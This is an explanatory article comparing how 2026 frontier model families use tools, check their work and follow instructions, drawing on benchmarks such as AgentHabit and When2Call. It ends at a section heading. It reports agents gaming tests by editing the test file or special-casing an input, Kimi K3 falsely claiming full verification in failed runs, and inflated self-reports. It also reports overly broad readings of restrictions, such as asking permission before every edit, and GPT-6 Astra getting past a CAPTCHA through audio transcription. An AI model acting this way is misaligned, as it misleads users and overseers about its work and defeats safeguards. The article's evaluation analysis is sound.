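# Differences in tool use, verification and instruction following across frontier language model families

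## What do tool use, verification and instruction following mean in an agent?

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. Companies sell agents for programming, research and office work, and most of the models inside them come from a few developers: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

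Agents differ in how they work as well as in how much they get right. Some search the web when others answer from memory. Some rerun the tests before reporting a fix, while others report it immediately, and some do things the user ruled out and don't mention it. Tool use here means choosing whether and when to call a tool. Verification is any step an agent takes to check its work or answer before reporting it. Instruction following is doing what the user asked, within the limits the user set.

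### The loop

Take a small invented case. A shop's billing program, written in Python, has a function that rounds prices to the cent. One of its tests feeds in 2.675 and expects 2.68, but the function returns 2.67. The user asks an agent to make the failing test pass without editing the test file. The run then goes like this:

1. The software around the model sends it the user's instruction, together with some standing instructions and a description of each tool.
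2. The model takes a turn. It may think for a while, and then it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments (here, "read" and the name of the billing file).
3. The software carries out the call. The model cannot open a file by itself.
4. The software adds the result, or an error message, to the text the model sees.
5. The model takes another turn with all of this in view. It might edit the function, run the test or open a second file, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
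6. At some point the model writes a message with no tool call in it, or calls a special "finish" tool. This is the final report: the rounding now works and the test passes.

The software in this list is the harness. It presents the tools to the model, manages how much of the earlier text stays in the model's context, returns errors and controls when a run stops. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses made by model developers, and OpenHands is a harness that works with models from many companies. The choice of harness can affect which model does better. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed places on the same tasks when only the harness changed. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final report.

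Most current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts or answers. The usual labels run from "high" through "xhigh" to "max", and results from different settings are hard to compare. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. But Opus ran at xhigh and Astra at high, so the scores don't show which model is better, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) pointed out. Li and colleagues requested high effort throughout, but still cautioned that the same label may not mean the same thinking budget in two harnesses.

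### Three decisions in one run

After reading the rounding function, the agent can write a repair from memory or run something first. Suppose it recalls that Python does not always round halves up, and swaps in a decimal routine that does. The answer is still 2.67, because Python stores 2.675 as a binary number very slightly below 2.675, so there is no half to round up. Running one line of code would have shown this. This is under-calling, where the agent doesn't use a tool it needs to get the answer right. Over-calling is making a tool call when the model would have done as well without it. For example, the agent might read all forty files in the project and search the web for accounting rounding conventions before making a change it could have made after the first file. The user then waits longer and is billed for more tokens, the units of text by which developers charge.

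Some interfaces let a programmer force a model to call a tool. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects such a request with an error, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the choice of whether to call a tool stays with the model, where an evaluator would want to observe it.

The agent then has to check its edit. The code now converts the price to decimal text before rounding, and the function returns 2.68. But it also returns a different type of number from before, and the program crashes when another part of it adds a shipping fee, because Python can't add the two types. If the agent reports back at this point, its test passes but the checkout is broken. If any test covers the checkout, running the full suite exposes the crash in seconds. Checking also has no natural end. After fixing the crash and seeing the suite pass, the agent could run the suite four more times, try a thousand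 random prices and reread its edit line by line. Verification is excessive when the errors it is likely to catch don't justify the extra time and computation. That threshold depends on the stakes, and trying a thousand random prices might be sensible for a bank.

An agent may be tempted to break the restriction on editing the test file, since changing 2.68 to 2.67 there would make the test pass in a single edit. It can also obey the restriction's wording but defeat its purpose by adding a line to the function that returns 2.68 whenever the input is exactly 2.675. The opposite fault is to read the restriction more broadly than the user meant, for example by refusing to run the test file, refusing to add a new test for the shipping bug in a separate file, or asking permission before every edit. If the test itself is wrong, the agent should leave the file alone and tell the user, even though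 the task stays unfinished.

### Habit and ability

None of these errors has to come from a lack of skill. An agent that reports without running the suite may be able to run it and read the output. A model's ability, meaning what it can do when a task demands it, is different from its habits, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' habits separately from their success. The study had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each and labelled the resulting 4,644 trajectories on 23 behaviours, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. GPT models often finished without running any code, while Claude and Alibaba's Qwen models often ran code both before and after their first substantive answer. In one example, a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically.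 Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. Neither response is a mistake, since some parents want tailored advice and others want a quick answer. Similarly, a traveller may want a few quick suggestions or a researched itinerary. Because the tasks allow many reasonable approaches, the results show how a model works but not whether its approach produces more correct answers.

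Two agents can also get nearly the same score with different amounts of work. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its general index and Claude Opus 5, at max effort, 63. On AA-Briefcase, the firm's private set of long office tasks, Grok took about 53 turns per task, while Claude took about 103 and used roughly four times as many input tokens, according to the firm's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Claude ranked higher on AA-Briefcase, so some of the extra turns may have improved its work, but the averages don't show how many.

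Whether longer runs go with better work also depends on the tasks. Li and colleagues compared the number of model calls in solved and failed tasks. Solved tasks took more calls in 17 of 20 pairings of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 4 and in 18 of 20 on TUA-Bench, a set of general terminal tasks, but in only 1 of 21 on ALE-CLI, which consists of professional workflows. These are correlations, and hard tasks may themselves lengthen a run. Still, the results are evidence against any general rule that either thorough or brisk agents are better.

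A model can become more capable while one of its habits gets worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. The post offers his opinion and user reactions he gathered, not a measurement, but a benchmark of hard problems would not detect this kind of failure.

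### What a score leaves out

Suppose a grader runs the billing program's tests at the end and awards 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The careful agent gets 1, but so do an agent that guessed right and checked nothing, the one that edited the test file, and the one that added a special case for 2.675. If the grader first restores the original test file, the agent that edited it gets 0, the same score as an agent that tried honestly, failed and said so. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the agent looked anything up, checked its work or kept to the restriction.

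Li and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in a harness called openJiuwen, and it failed 45 of them. They read the failures by hand and found that the agent had written a final report in 35 of them, each claiming that it had verified every specified requirement. In three of those 35 runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks and attributed it to something outside its work. All 45 failures score zero, but a user who received one of the 35 confident reports would be worse off than a user whose agent ran out of time.

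A high score can also mislead. In one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. Under three different harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle, which many users would prefer to having the model bypass it. Under two of them, the run ended there and scored 0. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue, then sent it again. The model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle, got through and scored 1.

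Claims about new models need the same care. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a model that "checks its own work more carefully" and reports a score of 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Better checking may explain part of the gain, but Grok 4.7 also has a larger base model and had a longer training run, and SpaceXAI tested it at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 at high. Separating these causes would require counting what the two models did in their trajectories.

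A trajectory shows which commands the agent ran, in what order, what they returned, and whether the final report matches them. In the billing case, it shows that the agent edited the test file and didn't run the tests. A trajectory can also show who started each step. Li and colleagues distinguish between steps the model took on its own, steps it took after a harness message, and steps the harness performed for it. Without that distinction, the CAPTCHA run would look like the model's own idea.

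Because reading thousands of trajectories is slow, Song and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. Their judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read each trajectory without being told which model had produced it, assigned one label at a time and cited its evidence. They chose it after having three people label 17 trajectories and comparing four candidate judges with the majority view. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with that view in about 84% of cases, the best of the four. Disagreement on roughly one label in six matters little when the gap between two models is large, but a good deal when it is small. The judge also comes from a family that the benchmark profiles. Hiding the names helps, but a model's style may still identify it.

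### The current models, and the ones in the studies

A model family is the set of models one developer releases under one name, in several sizes and generations. Its members can differ a great deal. OpenAI's newest generation, released on 17 November 2026, has [GPT-6.2 Astra for complex projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work], according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2*.

 

Anthropic released its flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only vetted organisations can use it. IBTimes UK reported that the company still recommends the older Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

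Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, is SpaceXAI's latest full release. Elon Musk described Grok 4.8 as unfinished on 10 November. Only a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, reports that some users have since begun to try it.

Among models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led the Artificial Analysis (2026) ranking on 27 October. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher, but Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from 16 November, is closed, although the company has published the weights of other Qwen models. Meta's Muse Wonder is near the top of the user-voted Arena ranking for late November, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced.

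Studies take months to run and write up, and developers now release models faster than that. The table lists the leading models at the end of November 2026 alongside those in the two studies above.

| Family | Leading model, end of November 2026 | Tested by Song and colleagues | Tested by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-6 Astra |
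| Claude | Claude Fable 5.2 | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5 |
| Gemini | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.7 Flash | none |
| Grok | Grok 4.7 | none | none |
| Qwen | Qwen4-Max | Qwen 3.7 Max, Plus and Flash | none |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
| Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro | none | Kimi K3 |
| GLM | GLM-5.3 | none | GLM-5.3 |

GLM is the only family whose current model has been tested. Most published measurements are one or two releases behind, and a new release can change a model's habits as easily as its scores. Every finding therefore has to be reported with its model version. For example, Song and colleagues' evidence that GPT rarely runs code comes from GPT-5.6 and its contemporaries on everyday tasks, and the finding may or may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra.

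## Do model families have stable working habits?

Individual models have habits that carry over across tasks, and models that a developer releases together tend to share them. The evidence for shared habits is much weaker across different generations of a family and between models of very different sizes.

Most of the evidence on model families comes from AgentHabit, a benchmark that Song and colleagues at Seoul National University published in September 2026. Its design limits what its profiles can show.

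### How AgentHabit profiles a model

Song and colleagues looked for habits in 408 trajectories, which came from eight models each doing one task in each of 17 domains three times. In one task the user asks whether rooftop solar panels would pay off, and in another how to split an advertising budget. Three authors and three language models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6) read the trajectories and proposed ways in which they differed. GPT-5.6 Sol merged the 716 proposals, many of them duplicates, into 29, and three reviewers then cut those to 23.

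Each of the 23 axes is a question about how the agent worked, with a fixed set of labels as possible answers. One axis is whether and how the agent checked its first checkable result. The agent may have used a tool, shown a manual check such as a worked equation, claimed a check without showing one, or shown no check. Another label, N/A, covers runs in which the question doesn't arise.

For the benchmark, the team wrote 86 new tasks based on Anthropic's published categories of real Claude requests, leaving out those that are mainly software engineering. Each of the 18 models did every task three times. Every agent had a Python tool, a way to ask the user a question, a tool for submitting its work, and a web search that returned only titles, links and snippets. Most models ran at medium reasoning effort, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran with its thinking off, so its profile is hard to compare with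 the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol played the user. It worked from a sheet of private facts, volunteering some, giving others only when the agent asked, and never revealing a few. After each submission it accepted the work, asked for a change or gave up. Three people rated 74 of its messages for naturalness, fit with the conversation and consistency, and the averages fell between 4.55 and 4.68 out of 5. The messages are plausible, but real users may be less patient or less clear. This matters most for the axes on asking questions and responding to criticism, and less for those on search and code. When the agent is also a GPT model, both sides of the conversation come from the same model family.

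The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the human majority 84% of the time, not counting the 7% of labels on which all three people disagreed. Any two people agreed only about 63% of the time, so some of these axes are partly a matter of interpretation. Gemma 4 31B agreed with the majority almost as often as Qwen, at 81.6%, and Qwen was chosen on a tie-break. A single judge labelled the whole benchmark, so if it misreads one model's style, the error will look like a habit of that model.

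### What the families do differently

The table gives the tendencies that Song and colleagues describe. A dash means that they name no family tendency for that habit.

| Habit | GPT | Claude | Qwen | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | Tends to state its assumptions | Tends to state its assumptions | Often fills the gap silently | Often fills the gap silently |
| Requirements conflict | Usually explains the conflict and offers an alternative | Usually explains the conflict and offers an alternative | More often changes or breaks a requirement without making this clear | Does so more often still |
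| Running code | Often none | Often before and after the first answer | Often before and after the first answer | Often none (Gemma) |
| Searching the web | Less | More (Opus 5) | More | Less (Gemma) |
| Stating uncertainty | Tends to state it (GPT-5.6) | – | Often leaves it out | – |
| Suggesting next steps | – | Tends to suggest several | Often suggests none | – |

The smaller GPT and Claude models are exceptions in the first two rows. The search pattern is also less uniform than the code pattern.

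The habits in the first two rows have the clearest consequences for users. Someone who relies on public transport might book a room based on an agent's travel plan, then discover that the plan assumes a car. If the agent had stated that assumption, they could have caught the problem before booking. Writing more code or searching more is less clearly useful, because users differ in how much research they want.

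Averaged over 14 of the models, 59.6% of first checkable results came with no visible check. After a user corrected or challenged the agent, the share without a visible recheck was 36.6%, which suggests that models check more when challenged. The models made no web search in 47.7% of runs. In 56.5% of the runs where they used code, its main purpose was to calculate something for the answer. Each share excludes runs to which the question didn't apply.

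### How alike are models from one family?

Song and colleagues compare two models using a measure called profile similarity. For each axis, they take the share of runs with each label and compute the total variation distance between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For example, an axis might have two labels, "runs code" and "runs no code". If model A runs code in 80% of its runs and model B in 30%, the shares differ by 0.5 on each label, so the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A distance of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means the two models have no label in common.

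The researchers average this distance over the 23 axes and subtract the result from 1. If models A and B matched exactly on the other 22 axes, their similarity would be 1 − 0.5/23, or about 0.98, so a large difference in one habit can have little effect on the total. The measure also gives emoji the same weight as checking. Because it compares only overall shares, two models that each run code on half the tasks count as identical on that axis even if they choose opposite halves.

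Mean similarity was 0.93 among the three GPT-5.6 models and 0.91 within each of the Qwen 3.7 and Gemma 4 families, compared with 0.80 across all 91 pairs of the 14 models in this comparison. The three Claude models averaged 0.77, slightly below the overall mean, and this gap remained when the researchers resampled the task domains.

Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 differed particularly strongly, so a finding about Opus may not hold for other Claude models. But Haiku 4.5 is both smaller and from an older generation than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the study can't separate the effects of size and generation. Generation also limits what the high similarity figures show, because Sol, Terra and Luna all belong to GPT-5.6, and the Qwen and Gemma trios each come from a single generation. These figures are good evidence that models from the same family and generation share habits, but they don't show much about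 whether GPT-5.6 resembles GPT-5.4. The study included one Gemini model and no Grok models, so it has no similarity figure for either family.

The total also hides where two models differ. On 17 separate tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Gemma 4 12B had a similarity of about 0.60. Their largest distances were on these axes:

- how they checked their first result (0.673)
- what they used code for (0.667)
- when they ran code (0.647)
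- how they rechecked after feedback (0.647)

The distance for search frequency was 0.549, compared with 0.163 for tailoring the answer to the user and 0.144 for decorative symbols. For this pair, at least, the models differ far more in tool use and checking than in presentation. But the two code figures partly count the same difference, since a model that runs no code is marked N/A for what it used code for.

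### Do the habits survive a change of task?

A stable habit should appear across different sets of tasks. To test this, Song and colleagues built a profile of a model from some of the 86 tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the remaining tasks. With a tenth of the tasks, the closest profile belonged to the same model 80% of the time and to the same family 99% of the time, so nearly all the mistakes were between models in the same family. With half the tasks, the figures rose to 90% and 100%. With a single task, they were 42% and 64%.

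This is strong evidence that working habits are stable within AgentHabit. But every profile came from the same tools, simulated user and judge. AgentHabit also largely left out programming, where companies use agents heavily.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real software repairs. They used fixed rules rather than a judge model to sort each tool call into types such as searching, editing and testing. They then compared 60 pairs of agents that ran different models in the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the two agents differed on at least three of six measures, which included the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of test runs. When the researchers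 split one agent's repeated runs in half and compared the halves, differences that broad appeared in only 0.8% of splits. Neither chance variation between runs nor the harness, which both agents in a pair shared, can explain the result.

Badertdinov and Golubev also tried to recognise agents by their habits. They used eight features, such as how often an agent ran tests and whether it stopped without verifying its last edit, to match 111 agents across two separate sets of code repositories. The first guess was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. When they matched 16 agents across programming languages, using slightly different features, the first guess was right 90.3% of the time. The agents in the repository test had not all attempted the same tasks, and Badertdinov and Golubev accept that this may have helped the matching. In both tests, an "agent" is a model together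 with its harness and effort setting, so a correct match may be partly due to the harness.

Studies disagree on how much an agent's behaviour depends on the model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) concludes that the model is the main influence on how coding agents behave, while *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found that the harness had the larger effect in 44 of 63 comparisons. For agents that browse the web, *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that on-page actions were enough to tell 14 frontier models apart, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false matches) of up to 96%.

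Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tried to remove the harness's effect from the comparison. They analysed 27,803 public trajectories from 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. For each trajectory, they computed 318 features of the agent's actions and word choice. They estimated the average effect of each task type and harness on every feature and subtracted it. They then kept a feature only if it was steady within a task, ranked the models similarly across tasks, and differed enough between models. Only 79 of the 318 features met all three criteria.

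The thresholds were also modest. A feature could pass with an average correlation of 0.3 between tasks and a tenth of the remaining variation lying between models, which leaves nine-tenths between runs of the same model. The subtraction also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount, which may not be true. The results support the existence of stable habits but also show that many features of a run are poor evidence about the model that produced it.

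An agent may repeat the same approach on one task without keeping it across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, measured both kinds of consistency in about 9,000 programming runs. They trained a classifier to predict success from 12 features of a run, calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and scored how similar these contributions were between runs. An agent built on Llama 405B scored 0.348 when it repeated a task but 0.071 across different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both.

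That gap between Claude and Llama deserves little weight. All the Llama agents shared one harness, the gap across tasks largely disappeared when the raw features were compared, and the models are old. The Llama result is still a useful warning to evaluators that running one task many times may make an agent look more predictable than it is.

### Do habits last from one generation to the next?

Badertdinov and Golubev compared successive Claude Opus and GPT models on 110 programming tasks in one harness. Opus 4.6 took an average of 47 actions per task, Opus 4.8 took 33 and Opus 5 took 48, so the Opus 4.8 figure would have been a poor predictor of its successor's. GPT-5.4 took 24 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 13.

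One difference did persist. Every Opus model took more actions than every GPT model, which fits AgentHabit's finding that GPT models often run no code on everyday tasks. However, the Opus models ran at high effort and the GPT models at medium. At xhigh effort, GPT-5.5 took 43 actions, more than Opus 4.8 at high. AgentHabit ran both families at medium, so different effort labels can't explain the gap it found. A reasonable first guess is that a new GPT model at an ordinary effort setting will do less before it answers than an Opus model, but that is a poor guess for a GPT model at a high setting.

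Zhao and colleagues also found that newer models across the field generally score higher on planfulness, one of six broad traits into which they grouped their stable features. GPT-5.1 scored lowest on this trait, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored highest. Some of the apparent difference between families may therefore be due to the age of the models.

### Can models describe their own habits?

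Asking a model about its habits would be cheaper than collecting and labelling thousands of trajectories. Song and colleagues turned each axis into a multiple-choice question about what the model usually does, then asked 14 models each question ten times, varying the order of the options. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of axes, compared with 33.3% for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 34.8%, barely above chance.

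The average overstates the accuracy of the self-reports. Each model's answers matched the behaviour of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time, almost as often as they matched its own. Most of the answers therefore seem to describe how assistants in general behave. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of axes and that of other models on 31.8%.

Some errors in the models' self-reports make them look better than they are. In 96.4% of answers, the models reported that they openly admit a mistake after criticism, but they did so in only 22.9% of the relevant runs. All of them reported every time that they explain conflicting requirements and offer an alternative, but this happened in only 42.8% of cases. In contrast, the models underreported their searching and checking. They answered "No web search" 77.9% of the time but skipped searching in only 47.7%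 of runs. They reported showing no check of their first result 75.7% of the time, compared with an actual rate of 59.6%. A general bias toward looking good can't explain both patterns.

Personality questionnaires are also a poor substitute for examining an agent's runs to see whether it checks its work. Zhao and colleagues compared their six traits with models' self-reported scores on the Big Five, a standard set of human personality dimensions. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

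### Can a user or developer change them?

Song and colleagues tried to change habits in two ways, both only on Gemma models. First, for each axis, they found the label a model showed least often and added an instruction to the prompt to produce that behaviour. The average frequency of the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in Gemma 4 31B and from 3.3% to 21.5% in Gemma 4 12B.

A few axes account for most of that rise. In the 31B model, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while sourcing claims throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. The median gain was 5.8 percentage points.

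Three of the instructions concerned checking. The first told the model to review its initial result internally and briefly mention that it had done so, without showing the check. Such claims rose from 2.2% to 46.5% in Gemma 4 31B, but only from 1.3% to 8.9% in Gemma 4 12B. The second asked for the same kind of claim about a recheck after the user's feedback. These claims barely changed in the 31B model (5.3% to 5.0%) and rose slightly in the 12B model (5.6% to 7.8%). The third told the model to use code mainly to test an answer it had already drafted. The share of runs in which testing was the main use of code rose from 0.4% to 1.2% in the 31B model and from 0.6% to 1.9% in the 12B model. In both models, claims of a first check therefore increased more than testing with code did. These figures may leave out some testing, because a run that both calculates and tests may count as calculation.

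These experiments probably understate what an ordinary instruction can do. The researchers always asked for the rarest behaviour, which was sometimes one that nobody wants, such as delivering no output. Other behaviours depend on events outside the model's control. For example, an agent can't restore a forgotten requirement after a reminder if the simulated user never gives one.

The second method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The team trained one copy of Gemma 4 12B to imitate 258 Claude Opus 5 trajectories and another to prefer an Opus trajectory over one of Gemma's own for the same task. Before fine-tuning, Gemma's similarity to Opus was about 0.604. Afterwards it was 0.601 for the imitation copy and 0.607 for the preference copy, and neither change was statistically significant.

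Training can still change a model's habits. The first copy of Gemma received only 27 updates and the second 75, all to a small set of added weights, and both stayed very close to the original. Developers train on a much larger scale, and their models' habits can change abruptly from one version to the next. In the comparison by Badertdinov and Golubev, Opus 4.6 used a command that prints only selected lines for 6.9% of its file reads. Opus 4.7 did so for 58.8%, in the same harness and at the same effort setting.

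## When do models call tools, and when should they?

An agent should call a tool when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. Let p₀ be the agent's chance of being right without the tool, p₁ its chance with the tool, V the value of a right answer and c the cost of the call, in the same units as V. The agent should call when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Suppose the value of a correct answer, V, is 1 and the cost of a tool call, c, is 0.10. An agent with a 0.90 chance of being correct alone and a 0.95 chance with the tool gains 0.05, which is less than c, so it should answer directly. If its chance alone is 0.40, it gains 0.55 and should call the tool. If V is 5, the gain in the first case is worth 0.25, so the agent should call the tool there too. The cost includes the user's waiting time and fees for the tool and the extra tokens.

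Even a free tool call can be a mistake. A web search may return a wrong or irrelevant page, and an agent that would have answered correctly from memory may then repeat the error. In that case, p₁ is lower than p₀.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the decision into need (whether the model needs help), utility (whether this tool would help) and affordability (whether the help justifies the resources it uses). They point out that the benefit can't exceed the need, so an agent that is right 90% of the time without the tool can gain at most 10 percentage points. The agent also has to decide before it sees the tool's result. Its chance of being right without the tool depends only on the model and the question, but its chance with the tool also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

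### Need depends on the model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured over-calling and under-calling in four small open-weight models. They first had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and labelled the question as needing a tool for that model unless all ten answers were correct. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator.

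| | Called the calculator | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed it** | 438 (right choice) | 140 (under-calling) |
| **Didn't need it** | 1,526 (over-calling) | 1,896 (right choice) |

Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice on about 42% of the problems, and more than 90% of those errors were unnecessary calculator calls. On the same problems, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B more often failed to call the calculator when it needed to. It needed the calculator on 2,085 problems, compared with 578 for Qwen3-8B, and answered 1,559 of those 2,085 without it. A benchmark that gives each question the same label for all models would therefore score many of their choices incorrectly.

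The same model can also err in different directions on different tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, Qwen3-8B had a search tool and under-called it on 17.9% of questions and over-called it on 13.2%. Cheng and colleagues found that the four models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

Some of these "wrong" choices may have been sensible. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so most such questions would get the "needed" label, even though the model with a 0.90 chance in the example above was right not to call. A model that needs a tool may also be unable to use it. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a calculator for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. The model called the calculator on 97% of the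 problems and got 2% right. When the researchers kept its calls on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right.

### Small models call too readily

When2Call and When2Tool test different reasons not to call a tool. In When2Call, the model has a suitable tool, but some requests leave out details that the tool requires. For example, one user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device. The model should ask for these details, because it would otherwise have to invent them to make the call. When2Tool includes tasks that the model can usually do without a tool.

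In a separate paper also titled *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families on When2Call. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that required one. When they should have asked a question instead, they avoided calling a tool only 2% to 42% of the time. A model that always called a tool would score 100% on the first measure, so a benchmark containing only tasks that need tools can't show whether a model also calls them when it shouldn't.

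The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action." Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 38% to 79% on the cases that required no call, but fell from 96% to 68% on the cases that required one. Ministral 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 87% on the no-call cases and fell from 92% to 36% on the others, which lowered its overall accuracy. The instruction made the models ask more often, even when they already had the details.

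Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to a built-in bias toward calling tools. They identified some internal features that are more active when a model calls a tool and others that are more active when it asks. When the two groups were equally active in Qwen3.5-4B, the estimated chance of a call was still 89%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to cancel this bias had a milder effect than the prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, no-call accuracy rose to 55% and call accuracy fell only to 92%. The method didn't help the two Gemma models.

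*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of tasks that cover calculation, factual knowledge and following step-by-step procedures, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one to answer a question about an invented place that appears only in the tool's data. Without instructions on how much to use tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, about two per task.

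Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced tool calls, but not selectively. The table gives the average change across six Qwen3 and Llama models.

| Difficulty | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 |

For each call avoided, accuracy fell almost three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Because accuracy fell even on easy tasks, some of the calls avoided there must have been useful. A gentler instruction to use tools only if necessary had almost no effect on the number of calls. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, was an exception. Under the "sparingly" instruction, its accuracy rose slightly on easy and medium tasks and barely changed on hard ones.

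Asking a model to first consider whether it needed a tool wasn't a reliable fix either. It helped some Qwen models skip easy calls, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The Llama model often wrote that it would use a tool but never produced a valid call.

### Do models know when they need a tool?

Sun and colleagues argue that models' internal activity indicates when they need a tool, but that the models fail to act on this information. Their evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity just before it starts to answer. The probe was compared on pairs of tasks, one that the model could do alone and one that it couldn't. In 89% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model, the probe gave the task the model couldn't do alone a higher score for needing a tool.

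Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training two probes, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and one to predict whether it would call it. When the model chose its next word, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. In most of the errors the researchers traced in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

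It may be too strong to say that the model "knows" when it needs a tool. A probe shows that information about this need is present in the model's activity, but the model may never have learned to use it when deciding whether to call a tool. In arithmetic, the probe might be detecting little more than long numbers. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on TruthfulQA, and they suggest that this is because the difficulty of a factual question is hard to judge from its wording.

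The signal is still useful in practice. Cheng and colleagues used the probe to force or block tool calls on questions not used to train it. Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues used their probe to begin the model's response with a sentence stating either that it needed a tool or that it didn't. On average, the six models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, a much better trade-off than with the "sparingly" instruction.

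Whether a model should call a tool depends on both whether it needs help and whether the tool would provide it. Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers on six open-weight models. For most of the models, the classifiers predicted need better than the model's own statements did. The researchers were much less successful at predicting whether the tool would help. All of these methods require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't apply them to closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

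### A frontier model can make both mistakes

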